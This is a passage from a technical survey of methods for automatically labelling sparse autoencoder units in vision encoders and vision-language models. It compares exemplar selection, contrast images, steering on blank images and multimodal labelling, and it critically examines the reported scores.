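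An explainer that always gives a label can make a meaningless unit look meaningful. *Does AI See like Art Historians?* (2026) compares automatic labels with those of art historians for 128 visual concepts found in a VLM. For one concept, the historians saw nothing in common among the images except human figures, while the automatic label described dimly lit scenes in some detail. The study therefore recommends using automatic labels only for coherent concepts. Letting the explainer decline to give a label, as Zhang and colleagues do, is one safeguard. Ferrando and colleagues do not include this option in their prompt, and they also ask the explainer to favour a more general interpretation, which may make its labels too broad.

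Some researchers exclude some units before running the explainer. Chiaburu and colleagues average each unit's activations over a four-by-four grid per image and drop units that are positive in 320 grid cells or fewer across the image set. They rank the remaining units by mean activation over all images and explain the top 200. This avoids units with too few exemplars, but it favours units that activate often and over large areas, so the results provide little evidence about rare units.

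### Testing the choices one at a time

Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, tested how much such choices matter. They used three very different image sets:

- **Faces:** SynthFace, a collection of photorealistic faces rendered from 3D models.
- **Tissue:** Hancock, microscope images of tissue from patients with head and neck cancer.
- **Satellite images:** BigEarthNet, pictures of land in ten European countries.

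Their SAEs work on image-level vectors and have 512 units for the faces and satellite images and 768 for the tissue. Because a unit at this level has no active patches to highlight, the researchers showed the explainer contrast images, which do not activate the unit, and asked for the one visual concept that the exemplars have and the contrast images lack. GPT-4.1 wrote the labels, and for the faces the researchers repeated the experiments with Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller open model.

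They scored each label by detection F1, which measures how well a judge, given only the label, picks out the activating images from a balanced set. Guessing scores about 50 percent. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' scores, detection F1 here uses new images and penalises labels that also fit non-activating images.

The encoders were DINOv3 and, for tissue, UNI2, neither of which is a VLM. When Meissen and colleagues labelled face units from CLIP and SigLIP with one version of the pipeline, the scores were 67.3 and 69.2, compared with 67.2 for DINOv3. This suggests that the pipeline works about as well on the encoders that VLMs use, although the best settings may differ.

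The reported smallest reliable difference between two settings is 0.6 points for faces, 0.9 for tissue and 0.5 for satellite images. These limits are probably too low. They account only for the random choice of test images, and the formula behind them assumes five evaluation runs per setting; with one run, it gives about 1.3 points for faces. The default setting also scores 60.9 on faces in one comparison and 59.9 in another, though it appears to be the same setting in both. Differences of about one point are therefore weak evidence that one setting is better than another.

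### Number and layout of the exemplars

More exemplars gave better labels on all three sets. On faces, F1 rose from 48.2 with one exemplar, no better than guessing, to 57.0 with four, 59.3 with eight and 60.9 with 24. On tissue it rose from 64.3 to 68.1, and on satellite images from 63.4 to 69.7. Most of the gain came from the first four exemplars. Going from eight to 24 added only 1.6 points on faces, 0.2 on tissue and 1.0 on satellite images. On this evidence, it was reasonable for Zhang and colleagues and Ferrando and colleagues to use only five exemplars.

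Meissen and colleagues also compared four layouts: exemplars in one grid and contrast images in another, both in a single grid, each exemplar joined to a contrast image, and every image sent separately. On faces, two grids scored highest (59.9) and separate images lowest (56.1). Separate images scored highest on tissue images (69.6, compared with 67.9 for two grids) and satellite images (71.1, compared with 69.4). The layout mattered more for Qwen3-VL, which scored 59.0 on faces with two grids and 50.5 with separate images.

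The researchers attribute this to how the images are composed. The faces are aligned, so eyes and mouths are in the same place in every cell of a grid, which makes differences easy to spot. Tissue and satellite images have no common layout. Loss of detail in the grid is an unlikely explanation, because GPT-4.1 accepts images of up to 2,048 by 768 pixels without shrinking them. This is the size of a full grid, which has eight by three images of 256 by 256 pixels each.

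### How strongly the exemplars should activate the unit

The standard pipeline uses the images that activate a unit most strongly as exemplars. Meissen and colleagues compared this with drawing exemplars at random from all activating images above some percentile of activation. For example, if 1,000 images activate a unit and the threshold is the 80th percentile, random sampling draws 24 exemplars from the strongest 200, while the standard pipeline takes the strongest 24.

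On faces, F1 rose from 59.3 with a threshold at the 10th percentile to 65.0 at the 80th. Taking only the most extreme images gave 64.1, no better than a random draw from the top fifth. Moderate thresholds worked best on the other two sets, with F1 highest at the 40th percentile for tissue (69.9) and the 50th for satellite images (71.2). The most extreme images gave only 63.6 and 65.0, respectively.

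Meissen and colleagues explain this with a tissue unit for hypochromasia, where tissue takes up less stain than usual. The unit may activate most strongly on empty slides, which have no tissue to stain. An explainer shown empty slides can't infer that the unit is about staining. The face images come from a controlled rendering process that produces no such outliers. A second reason is that the most extreme images are often similar to each other, so the explainer can't tell which of their many shared properties matters.

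The loss comes mainly from the far end of the range. Raising the threshold for tissue images from the 10th to the 90th percentile lowered the score by only 0.5 points, but raising it from there to the most extreme images lowered it by another 4.7. For satellite images, each step lowered the score by 2.9 points. Drawing images at random from the top tenth or top half is therefore an easy improvement wherever outliers are likely. Real photographs probably contain outliers too, but Meissen and colleagues did not test the everyday photographs that most of the VLM work uses.

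They also tried the similarity filter of Hoang and colleagues, with contrast images added. It scored 64.2 on faces, 63.5 on tissue and 64.5 on satellite images, almost the same as using the most extreme images without a filter. Choosing similar images from the top of the ranking neither removes a group of similar outliers nor adds variety.

### Contrast images

Contrast images can reveal that a label is too broad if some of them fit the label but don't activate the unit. Meissen and colleagues compared five options, using the best threshold for each set. The table gives the detection F1 in percent, with GPT-4.1 as the explainer.

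| Contrast images | Faces | Tissue | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
| Random | 65.9 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| Nearest neighbour by image vector | 59.7 | 63.4 | 61.8 |
| Nearest neighbour by unit activations | 58.6 | 64.1 | 61.7 |
| Counterfactual pairs | 67.2 | 60.5 | 65.2 |

Random contrast images clearly helped on faces and satellite images, but the 0.6-point gain on tissue is too small to be meaningful. Qwen3-VL improved far more than GPT-4.1, from 52.9 to 66.9 on faces, so contrast images may matter most when the explainer is weak.

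Random contrast images can also produce misleading labels. In a separate test on faces with known attributes, "dark hair" received the label "Visible natural hair (no head coverings)". The two groups of images may well have differed in this way, but the label should have named hair colour.

The nearest-neighbour options are meant to find better contrast images, ones that match the exemplar in everything except the concept. The software takes the exemplar's vector, shifts it so that the unit's activation falls to a level typical of non-activating images, and picks the real image closest to the result. On all three sets, this gave worse labels than using no contrast images. Meissen and colleagues conclude that real images which differ in only one concept are rare. The nearest one differs in other ways too, and the explainer may name one of those. Another possible cause is that the researchers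 set the target activation near the upper end of the non-activating range (the 90th percentile for faces), so the contrast image may still contain a trace of the concept.

### Counterfactual pairs and the case of open water

When no suitable real image exists, a generative model can make one. A counterfactual pair consists of two generated images that should differ only in the unit's concept. To make a pair, Meissen and colleagues start from the vector $z$ of a real image and shift it along the unit's decoder direction $v$ until the activation reaches a chosen target $a^*$:

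$$z^* = z + \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\,\big(a^* - a(z)\big).$$

Here $a(z)$ is the current activation, measured as the projection $\langle v, z \rangle$ (plus a constant for SAE units). For example, if $v = (3, 4)$ and $z = (2, 1)$, then $a(z) = 10$ and $\lVert v \rVert^2 = 25$. A target of 20 gives $z^* = (3.2, 2.6)$, and a target of 0 gives $z^* = (0.8, -0.6)$. Both have the intended projection and keep the component of $z$ at right angles to $v$, so whatever $z$ encodes in that direction is unchanged.

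A diffusion model, which generates images from noise, then turns each of the two vectors into a picture. Meissen and colleagues trained one for the faces and one for the satellite images, which took about three and a half days on four A100 graphics processors. They used an existing public model for tissue. For an eyeglasses unit, the result is a face with glasses and, ideally, the same face without them.

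On faces, the pairs gave the best F1 of the five options, 67.2 against 65.9 for random contrast images. This lead is small given the noise in the scores, and it reversed when Qwen3-VL was the explainer, with 64.7 for the pairs and 66.9 for random images. The pairs had a somewhat larger lead, 87.5 against 85.2, in the test on 14 known attributes.

On tissue and satellite images, the pairs did worse than random contrast images and even worse than no contrast images. The researchers attribute this to the kind of concept. Glasses and hats are local additions, so removing them leaves the rest of the picture. Many satellite units respond to something that fills the image, such as open water. To remove the water, the diffusion model has to replace the whole scene, and the concept "open water" doesn't determine whether the replacement is forest, fields or a town. The explainer then compares two unrelated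 landscapes and can name any of their differences. "Dense cellular architecture" in tissue has the same problem.

Poor image generation could also explain part of the loss, since the explainer sees only generated images in this setting. Meissen and colleagues fed generated images back into the encoder and compared the new vectors with the originals. The average cosine similarity was 0.75 for faces and 0.84 for satellite images. By this measure, the satellite generator was more faithful than the face generator, which supports the explanation based on the kind of concept. They report no such figure for tissue, so the larger loss there could come from the generator.

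### Matching the settings to the images

No single setting was best on all three sets. More exemplars always helped, and random contrast images always beat nearest neighbours, but the other choices depended on the data. Three properties of an image set seem to predict which option is better:

- **Alignment.** If the same things are in the same place in every image, grids make comparison easier. Otherwise separate images are better.
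- **Outliers.** Clean, controlled images allow a high activation threshold. Real data with oddities such as empty slides call for a random draw from a wider range.
- **Kind of concept.** Counterfactual pairs suit things that one can add to or remove from a picture. Random contrast images are safer for concepts that fill it.

There is little evidence for each property on its own, because the faces have all three advantages and the other two sets have none. Everyday photographs are a mixed case, with many removable objects but no alignment and many outliers.

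The best choice of contrast images also varies between units of the same set. Of the 512 face units, 116 got a label scoring above 75 percent with either counterfactual pairs or random images, 54 only with the pairs, and 60 only with random images. For 281 units, more than half, neither method produced a label above that score. Keeping the better label for each unit would raise the average F1 to 72.1, although part of that gain comes from picking the higher of two noisy scores.

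## Switching a unit on and reading the effect in words or images

Ferrando and colleagues proposed labelling a unit by its effect. They switch the unit on inside the vision encoder while the encoder processes a blank image, ask the VLM to describe the image, and use the answer as the label. An explainer that works from exemplars gets the images that activate a unit, but no information about what the unit does once it is on.

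### Steering on a white image

The procedure for one unit has four steps:

1. The vision encoder receives an image whose pixels are all white.
2. At the layer where the SAE sits, the software adds the unit's decoder direction, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, to the vector at every patch position.
3. The remaining encoder layers process the changed vectors, and the result goes to the language model.
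4. The language model receives a prompt stating that the image highlights a visual or semantic element, and describes this element in one sentence.

If $w_i$ is the unit's decoder direction, $\tilde{I}$ the white image and $h_p$ the vector at patch $p$, the label is

$$\mathbf{e}_i \sim m_{\mathrm{exp}}\big(\mathbf{e} \mid P,\ \tilde{I},\ \mathrm{do}(h_p \leftarrow h_p + \alpha w_i \ \text{for all } p)\big).$$

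The "do" marks an intervention, meaning that the software changes the vectors directly instead of looking for an image that produces them. In Gemma 3, all 4,096 positions receive the same addition. This is roughly what the encoder would contain if the unit had an activation of $\alpha$ on every patch of an otherwise empty picture. (One sentence in the paper describes replacing the vectors, but the formula and the surrounding text describe addition.)

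If $\alpha$ is too small, the language model still receives what amounts to a white image, and if it is too large, the later layers process vectors unlike any that occurred in training. Ferrando and colleagues chose the strength on a validation set of 500 units. The formula has a single $\alpha$, so a value that works well on average may be too small for some units and too large for others. Black images and random noise gave similar results to white images.

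Steering needs no image set, so it can label even units that few available images activate. But it needs a language model that can take the encoder's output as input, and DINOv2 on its own has none. The label is output-centric, meaning it describes what the unit makes the VLM output, which may differ from what activates the unit.

The researchers also tested a hybrid method. They showed the explainer the unit's top five images, marked with masks or heatmaps, and added the decoder direction while the encoder processed them. The prompt was the same as for ordinary exemplar labels.

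### How the three methods compare

The table gives each method's AUROC, which here is the chance that an image generated from the label activates the unit more than a random photograph does. The explainers, Gemma 3 27B and InternVL3-14B, each labelled units from their own vision encoder.

| Method | Gemma 3, middle layer | Gemma 3, later layer | InternVL3, middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering on a white image | 0.675 | 0.773 | 0.655 |
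| Top images, masks | 0.723 | 0.782 | 0.768 |
| Top images, heatmaps | 0.791 | 0.857 | 0.775 |
| Hybrid, masks | 0.788 | 0.810 | 0.823 |
| Hybrid, heatmaps | 0.838 | 0.908 | 0.833 |

Steering alone had the lowest AUROC in all three cases, though it came close to masked exemplars at Gemma's later layer. It did better on region overlap, matching masked exemplars at Gemma's middle layer (both had an average IoU of 0.211) and beating them at the later layer (0.204 against 0.194). Part of the AUROC gap may arise because the test hardly penalises contextual bias.

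The hybrid had the highest AUROC everywhere, about 0.05 above top images alone when both used heatmaps. Both methods used the same images and prompt, so the gain must come from the steering. Images generated from the hybrid's labels also activated the units more strongly, with an average activation of 0.505 on Gemma's middle layer with heatmaps, compared with 0.364 for top images alone. Region overlap and CLIP similarity changed little. On the same layer, masked hybrid labels had an IoU of 0.216, only 0.005 above either of the other methods.

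Steering labels also improved as the language model got larger. Ferrando and colleagues compared Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and kept everything else fixed. Both scores based on generated images rose with each increase in size, and overlap and CLIP similarity also tended to rise. They plot these results without printing the values, so the exact gain is hard to state. They expect steering to benefit from future language models, but three sizes of one model family are a narrow basis for that forecast.

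Steering alone produces weaker labels on average, but it can help to check exemplar labels. The closer in meaning a unit's steering label and exemplar label were, the better the exemplar label scored, except for CLIP similarity on Gemma. Agreement does not prove that a label is right, since both methods may simply do well on units for common objects, but it offers a low-effort way to decide which labels to look at first.

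Steering also revealed some properties that are hard to recognise in a handful of photographs. Ferrando and colleagues ranked the three labels for each unit by score, and steering labels came first about as often as exemplar labels. They found steering labels useful for low-level features such as textures. Two steering labels described blurred backgrounds that suggest depth and converging lines that suggest perspective. Thasarathan and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, had identified such features as unique to DINOv2, but these units came from a SigLIP encoder. Ferrando and colleagues call this finding anecdotal.

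### The bird and the branch

The clearest argument for steering is that labels based on a unit's top images can suffer from contextual bias, where the explainer names what usually accompanies the unit's trigger instead of the trigger. For one unit, the label from the top images was "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms." Steering on the white image gave "Dense cluster of thin, intertwining branches with small, dark berries," and the hybrid method gave "Flowering tree branch."

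More top images don't help if almost every branch in the image set has a bird on it. A white image avoids this problem because it contains no bird to distract the explainer. The steering label's mention of berries shows that its details may still be wrong, or at least specific to one version of the concept.

The comparison that showed the advantage of masks over heatmaps compared exemplar labels with steering labels for 300 selected units. Gemma 3 27B sorted every label into background, animal or other. On Gemma 3, the exemplar label named an animal while the steering label named a background for 125 units when the exemplars used heatmaps, and for 23 when they used masks.

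The Gemma 3 count of 125 doesn't match the printed 47.7 percent, which would be 143 units. The InternVL3 row also has a count of 125, so the Gemma count may be a copying error. The mismatch affects how much the hybrid seems to help. With heatmaps on Gemma 3, it named an animal for 116 units, which is 9 fewer than 125 but 27 fewer than 143. On InternVL3 it reduced the count by 8. Whichever Gemma count is right, most of the bias in the heatmap labels remained.

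The counts come from a selected sample, and the way they are defined favours steering. A unit is counted only if its steering label names a background, so steering's own count is always zero. The evidence that steering was right comes from its high overlap scores and from manual inspection. Ferrando and colleagues do not report the opposite error, where steering names a background for a unit that responds to an animal.

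### A bird on a blank image

Steering can produce errors of its own, because a model may describe something that isn't in the image even when no unit is switched on. Ferrando and colleagues gave the Gemma 3 models the white image and the usual prompt without steering. The 4B and 12B models correctly described an empty white space, but the 27B model described a "stylized depiction of a bird in flight" with curved wings and a streamlined body.

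The researchers suggest that the unnatural input may be the cause. The prompt probably contributes too. It tells the model that the image highlights an element and requires the answer to begin with "The highlighted element in the image is a", so a model that follows it can hardly answer that the image is empty.

This matters because the 27B model wrote the Gemma labels in the main comparison. If steering has little effect for some unit, its label may come from the prompt and the blank image instead. A false bird label would also be easy to miss in an SAE trained on ImageNet, where many units do respond to birds. The problem can't explain the overall results, since steering with random directions scored far lower than with the units' own directions. For individual units, one could compare each steering label with the answer for the unsteered image and reject labels that are too similar. Ferrando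 and colleagues don't report using such a filter.

### What a label costs

The researchers estimate cost in floating-point operations, with two operations per parameter and token. For a VLM with $P$ parameters that receives $n$ images, writing one label costs about

$$2P\,\big(T_{\mathrm{prompt}} + n\,T_{\mathrm{img}} + T_{\mathrm{label}}\big),$$

where the $T$ terms are the numbers of tokens in the prompt, one image and the label. Steering uses one image, while exemplar labels and the hybrid use five. For Gemma 3 27B, with 4,096 tokens per image and an assumed 150 tokens for prompt and label together, steering takes 4,246 tokens, or about $2.3 \times 10^{14}$ operations. Five images take 20,630 tokens, or about $1.1 \times 10^{15}$, which is 4.9 times as much.

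The methods that use exemplars must also scan an image set once to find each unit's top images. For this step, the researchers' formula charges the parameters of the whole VLM for every image token. That is far too much for these SAEs, because they sit inside a vision encoder with about 400 million parameters, and finding their activations does not require the language model. For 15,000 images, the formula gives about $3.3 \times 10^{18}$ operations, while the encoder alone needs about $4.9 \times 10^{16}$, or 1/67 as much. (The SAE's own encoder adds little.)

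The corrected scan takes about $6.4 \times 10^{12}$ operations for each of Gemma's 7,690 live units, less than 1 percent of the operations needed to write a label from five images. The researchers state that scanning accounts for most of the total computation when the image set is large. Their formula puts that threshold at roughly 39,000 images, but it rises to about 2.6 million if the scan runs only the encoder. For image sets of the usual size, steering therefore takes about a fifth of the computation per unit, and nearly all of the saving comes from showing one image instead of five. The formula is more accurate for an SAE inside the language model, such as that of Zhang and colleagues, because the scan then has to run part of the language model.

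### Turning a unit up and down in a picture

Researchers can also decode a steered unit into an image, which keeps the language model from adding things that are not there. *Decoding Vision Transformers* (2025) credits an early version to Daujotas, who steered units in the image encoder of a diffusion model and decoded the result. *One-Step is Enough* (2024) used a similar method on a text-to-image model, giving it an empty prompt, turning on the target unit at one block and switching off all other units there. This is much like how Ferrando and colleagues steer on a white image.

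*From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) starts from real photographs instead. Gu, Beattie and colleagues are interested in units that activate on nearly the same images and regions but stand for different properties, such as the presence of a pattern and its density. Top-activating images can't distinguish such units, even with the active patches highlighted.

Their method changes a unit's activation $z_p$ on a patch to $\gamma z_p$ and leaves the other units alone. The new patch vector is

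$$h'_p = h_p + (\gamma - 1)\,z_p\,w,$$

where $w$ is the decoder direction. If the activation is 6, then $\gamma = 0$ subtracts six times $w$, which removes the unit's contribution, and $\gamma = 2$ adds six times $w$. Because the method keeps the original vector and adds only the change, the SAE's reconstruction error does not enter the picture. The edit covers the smallest set of patches that holds 80 percent of the unit's total activation, with a minimum of four patches. The edited vectors pass through the encoder's last layer, and a separate decoder called RAEv2 rebuilds an image from them.

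The hypothesis is a pair of pictures, one with the unit turned down and one with it turned up. In one example, the images that activate the unit most suggest pale tail feathers, but they would also fit a prominent tail or a bird in flight. Turning the unit up makes the tail whiter, which suggests that the unit responds to colour. The method also works for encoders without a language model, such as DINOv3, if a matching image decoder exists.

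### Whether the edited pictures help

Gu and colleagues tested how well a judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra, could predict activations from different kinds of evidence. For each unit, they chose five pairs of new images that were similar overall but had very different activations, and the judge had to pick the image in each pair that activated the unit more. Random guessing would give 50 percent accuracy. The table shows the judge's accuracy in percent over 1,000 units per row. "Bottom" means images with low activations, and "edits" means the pictures with the unit turned down and up. The text labels come from the top images alone.

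| Image set and encoder | Text label | Top | Top and edits | Top and bottom | Top, bottom and edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NABirds, DINOv3 | 62.8 | 66.3 | 68.2 | 73.0 | 74.8 |
| NABirds, SigLIP 2 | 59.8 | 61.0 | 63.8 | 67.9 | 69.2 |
| CUB (birds), DINOv3 | 59.0 | 64.3 | 65.4 | 70.3 | 71.4 |
| CUB (birds), SigLIP 2 | 59.1 | 63.1 | 64.8 | 69.7 | 71.1 |
| Cars, DINOv3 | 61.5 | 67.4 | 68.4 | 73.2 | 74.3 |
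| Cars, SigLIP 2 | 61.4 | 65.5 | 66.0 | 69.4 | 71.0 |
| ImageNet, DINOv3 | 74.1 | 74.7 | 71.4 | 76.9 | 76.2 |
| ImageNet, SigLIP 2 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 72.3 | 73.5 | 73.9 |

Adding the edits to top and bottom images raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 points in seven of the eight rows. For DINOv3 on ImageNet, it lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, and adding the edits to top images alone lowered it further. With 5,000 pairs per row, the standard error of one accuracy is about 0.6 points, so the consistency of the gains is stronger evidence than any single gain. Adding bottom images to top images alone raised accuracy by 1.7 to 6.9 points, and this requires no steering or image decoder.

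The edits helped less when the judge received only text. In a smaller test with 200 NABirds units, the judge's accuracy was 62.9 percent with labels based on top images and 64.7 percent with labels that also drew on the edits. Accuracy was 67.3 percent with labels based on top and bottom images, and adding the edits to these brought no measurable gain (67.1 percent). When the judge saw all the images directly, it reached 72.9 percent. Gu and colleagues suggest that a single short sentence can't hold all the information in the images.

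The test also left out units with more than 20 percent of their activation on the background. Contextual bias is most likely in those units, so it remains unclear whether the edited pictures would have helped with the branch unit.

The edits themselves may also fail. Gu and colleagues fed the edited pictures back into the encoder and checked whether the unit's activation had changed in the intended direction. For units on patch vectors, it had done so in only 64.4 percent of cases. A viewer who interprets a picture that failed this check may describe something the image decoder introduced. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that, in diffusion models, being able to interpret a unit does not establish that one can control generation with it.

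Units on the CLS token, which summarises the whole image, need an extra step because the image decoder accepts only patch vectors. Gu and colleagues compute how sensitive the CLS unit is to each patch unit, multiply this by the patch unit's activation, and steer with a combination of the highest-scoring patch units. When they ranked patch units by sensitivity alone, 96 percent of the top 128 were inactive in the selected region.

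For CLS units, the activation changed in the intended direction in 87.0 percent of cases. The researchers compared this form of steering with following the gradient, the direction that raises the CLS unit's activation fastest. At one strength, the gradient raised the activation inside the model by 342.5, but after the picture was decoded and re-encoded, the activation was 18.5 lower than before. A combination of 256 patch units raised it by 99.8 inside the model and by 33.9 after re-encoding. A large effect inside the encoder therefore does not guarantee that the picture shows the unit's concept.

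### Training a model to describe decoder directions

Ferrando and colleagues use a VLM as it is. For text models, researchers have trained language models specifically to describe internal vectors. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 to turn a decoder direction into a label. They rescale the direction to length 1 and add it to the vectors $h_s$ of several prompt tokens at one layer:

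$$h'_s = h_s + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,\hat{v}.$$

Here $\hat{v}$ is the rescaled direction and $\bar{n}$ is the average length of the vectors it is added to, so $\alpha$ sets the strength relative to that length. The model learns to write the unit's known label, and only the components after the injection layer change during training. Once trained, the model can label new units without activating examples.

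The researchers took the training labels from Neuronpedia, a public collection of SAE units, and filtered them for quality. After training on 48,000 pairs, the 27B model produced labels that agreed with the existing ones for 52.3 percent of 1,000 randomly chosen test units that had passed the same filter. Agreement was 1.6 percent without this training and 36.4 percent with 1,500 pairs. The trained model also worked on a second SAE at the same layer without further training. Agreement varied little when units were switched on at strengths between 0.1 and 1.0, but fell to 18.9 percent at 0.01.

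The agreement figures do not show how often the labels are correct. The reference labels come from the texts that activate each unit most, and a model trained on them can learn their mistakes. Meng and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also show cases where the trained model's label seems more exact than the reference label, such as "forever" for a unit that the reference describes as lasting, enduring or eternal states. These cases suggest that the model does more than copy the style of its training labels, but the researchers selected them by hand.

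*SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a similar system for text models, trained on preferences between candidate labels. The more general model in *Activation Oracles* (2025) answers free-form questions about internal vectors, including SAE directions. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trains explainers to predict descriptions of internal features. Trained models can still give confident answers without evidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites an observation that such a model often answers even when its confidence is low, which resembles the bird on the white image.

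No published system seems to have been trained in this way on SAE units from a vision encoder, and Ferrando and colleagues list it as future work. The closest vision studies do without such training:

- **Class vectors.** *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (2023) maps the class vectors of image classifiers into CLIP's space and decodes each into a word. The vector for "grey owl" became "owl".
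- **Image tokens.** *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) uses the parts of Qwen3-VL that read printed text to put image tokens into words. Editing the same vectors made the model describe an ant as an iPod.
- **Answers to a fixed question.** In *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026), de Senneville, Bou and colleagues replace a VLM's language model with a linear approximation for one question, such as which word best describes an object's colour. Estimated from 16 images, it named colours absent from those images correctly in 51.2 percent of cases, compared with 72.1 percent for the full model.

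A VLM may need less of this training than a text model, because it has already learned to describe what its vision encoder produces. Steering gives meaningful labels without fine-tuning, which would fit this, although the scores for vision and text are not comparable. The training labels would still matter, because a model trained on labels from top images could learn to answer "bird" for the branch unit, even though its only input is the decoder direction.

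## Labelling units that respond to both images and text

Inside the language model of a VLM, one unit may activate on photographs of kayaks, on the word "kayak", or on both. A label written from images alone can therefore miss the text that a unit responds to. That text is hard to guess from the images, because SAE training doesn't require the words and pictures that activate a unit to match.

### Two hypotheses for one unit

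Lanza and colleagues ask the explainer for one hypothesis from images and another from text. Each sample in their data consists of an image, a question about it and an answer.

1. For each sample, the software averages a unit's activation over the 576 patches and, separately, over the text tokens (words or parts of words).
2. It picks the five samples with the highest image average and the five with the highest text average.
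3. For the visual hypothesis, LLaVA-72B sees the five images with the inactive patches blacked out, plus their questions and answers.
4. For the textual hypothesis, it sees the five texts with the activating tokens in brackets, plus the unmasked images.

In both cases the explainer may return no concept. Averaging over image and text tokens separately matters because an image has far more tokens than a text. Suppose a unit has an activation of 6 on five of 50 text tokens and zero on the other text tokens and all 576 image patches. Its average is 0.6 over the text tokens but about 0.05 over all 626 tokens.

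Zhang and colleagues' pipeline shows the explainer only masked images. Lanza and colleagues' main change is to add the questions and answers, arguing that masks remove too much context. They instruct the explainer to rely on the visible regions and give the text only marginal weight, but the text can still reveal what the mask hides. For example, if a unit responds to branches and the question is what the bird is doing, the explainer reads "bird" even though the bird is masked. Lanza and colleagues did not test for this.

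A unit counts as multimodal if its image and text hypotheses mean nearly the same thing. The software encodes both hypotheses with the text encoders of CLIP and ALIGN, another model with a shared image-text space, and requires a cosine similarity above 0.8 in each. If either similarity is lower, the software assigns the unit to the modality whose hypothesis better fits its own samples.

### The "Breakfast food" unit

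One multimodal unit has the label "Breakfast food". Its five texts are answers about meals, and the activating tokens include "eggs", "bacon" and "sausages", but also "and", "using", "over" and two commas. The paper prints only the final label, so the hypotheses and similarities in this example are invented. If the explainer wrote "breakfast food" for the images and "breakfast ingredients" for the texts, with cosine similarities of 0.90 in CLIP and 0.84 in ALIGN, the unit would count as multimodal. If the ALIGN similarity were 0.78, the unit would count as visual or textual, and one hypothesis would be discarded.

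The label fits the texts only loosely. Four of the five explain how to prepare or improve a dish, and one of these is about sandwiches and fries. "Ingredients in a recipe" would cover them better and also account for the commas and connecting words. Testing the unit on a dinner recipe and on a breakfast scene without cooking would help decide between the two labels, but the procedure includes no such test. The label of a kayak unit is open to similar doubt because the unit also activates on "ensure" in advice about safety precautions.

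The rule has two weaknesses. First, two unrelated texts can have a clearly positive cosine in CLIP, so the 0.8 threshold is hard to interpret without the typical value for unrelated labels, which Lanza and colleagues do not give. The choice of threshold strongly affects the result, since 223 of the 249 units with both hypotheses pass at 0.7 but only 23 pass at 0.9. Second, when a unit's hypotheses differ, the rule gives it a single label for one modality. A unit that responds to pictures of dogs and to words about tax is polysemantic, but its label describes only one of those responses.

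Agreement between the hypotheses is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the explainer receives both images and text in each prompt. The textual prompt first forbids using the images but later allows it "if absolutely necessary".

### Scores against the image-only baseline

To test a visual hypothesis, Lanza and colleagues take the images that produced it and blur the inactive regions. They then use CLIP or ALIGN to rank all the hypotheses by how well they match these images. The tested hypothesis passes if it ranks among the top $n$. The table gives the percentage of hypotheses that pass, with Zhang and colleagues' method as the baseline.

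| Top $n$ | Baseline, CLIP | Lanza and colleagues, CLIP | Baseline, ALIGN | Lanza and colleagues, ALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 45 | 13 | 47 |
| 2 | 22 | 61 | 20 | 65 |
| 3 | 26 | 69 | 24 | 69 |
| 4 | 29 | 75 | 26 | 74 |
| 5 | 31 | 79 | 27 | 80 |

The average gain is 41 percentage points with CLIP and 45 with ALIGN. (The paper's introduction describes the second figure as an improvement in cosine similarity, but it is a difference in pass rates.)

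The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because its hypotheses have fewer competitors. The baseline produced 1,391 visual hypotheses, while the new method produced 602, including multimodal ones. If these are the pools, ranking first among 602 is roughly as hard as placing in the top 2.3 among 1,391. At that cutoff, about 23 percent of the baseline's hypotheses pass with CLIP, compared with 45 percent for the new method. Pool size therefore explains part of the gain but not most of it.

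Selection may also explain some of the difference in scores, because the new method gave a visual hypothesis to fewer of the same 5,000 units and may have skipped the hard ones. Comparing the two methods' scores on the units that both labelled would test this, but the paper doesn't report those scores. The new method's scores, like Zhang and colleagues' own, come from the images that produced the hypotheses, so a label that is too narrow for the unit can rank first.

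In a second test, an external VLM sorts each hypothesis into one of six categories, such as object or colour, and CLIP and ALIGN score the images against the category name. With CLIP, the new method averages 22.0 and the baseline 20.8. With ALIGN, both average 16.7, almost exactly one sixth of 100. ALIGN apparently doesn't distinguish between the six categories on these images, so its scores provide no evidence about either method.

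The textual hypotheses had a better test, in which Llama-3.1-70B read randomly sampled sentences and judged whether each fitted the hypothesis (detection) and whether marked tokens did (fuzzing). The scores were 0.78 for detection and 0.80 for fuzzing, close to those of text-only SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B (0.81 and 0.83) and Gemma 2 9B (0.76 and 0.74). The visual half of a multimodal label has no comparable test on new images.

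Lanza and colleagues also held one textual, one visual and one multimodal unit at an activation of 60, about 20 times the average, while LLaVA told a story about a person. The multimodal unit seemed to change the story most, and effects were generally larger when the prompt included an image. One unit of each kind is too few to compare textual, visual and multimodal units in general.

### When a picture activates a unit on a word

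When a unit activates on a word, the cause may be an earlier image rather than the word. Text tokens in a VLM draw information from the image tokens before them, so a unit can activate on a word unrelated to the unit's meaning. This may be why the breakfast unit activates on commas.

In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) checked for the reverse error. They looked for units that activate more often on questions about spatial relations, then replaced the questions with neutral instructions, such as an instruction to describe how the items are arranged. About 60 percent of the candidate units still activated, while the rest had apparently depended on the wording of the question. The same swap would show which tokens in a multimodal unit's texts affect its activation.

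### Human raters and the depth of the layer

In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) had people judge whether the images and texts that activate a unit match. They trained SAEs of about 32,000 units on five layers of LLaVA-NeXT 7B, using a mix of image and text tokens from captioned pictures. For each sampled unit, raters saw examples from every tenth of its activation range, with images and texts shown separately. The raters described each set independently, or called it uninterpretable, and then said whether the descriptions matched.

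This design avoids two problems of the automatic rule. Raters compare meanings directly, without a cosine threshold, and they see weak activations as well as the strongest five. But the same person writes both descriptions, so the first can still influence the second.

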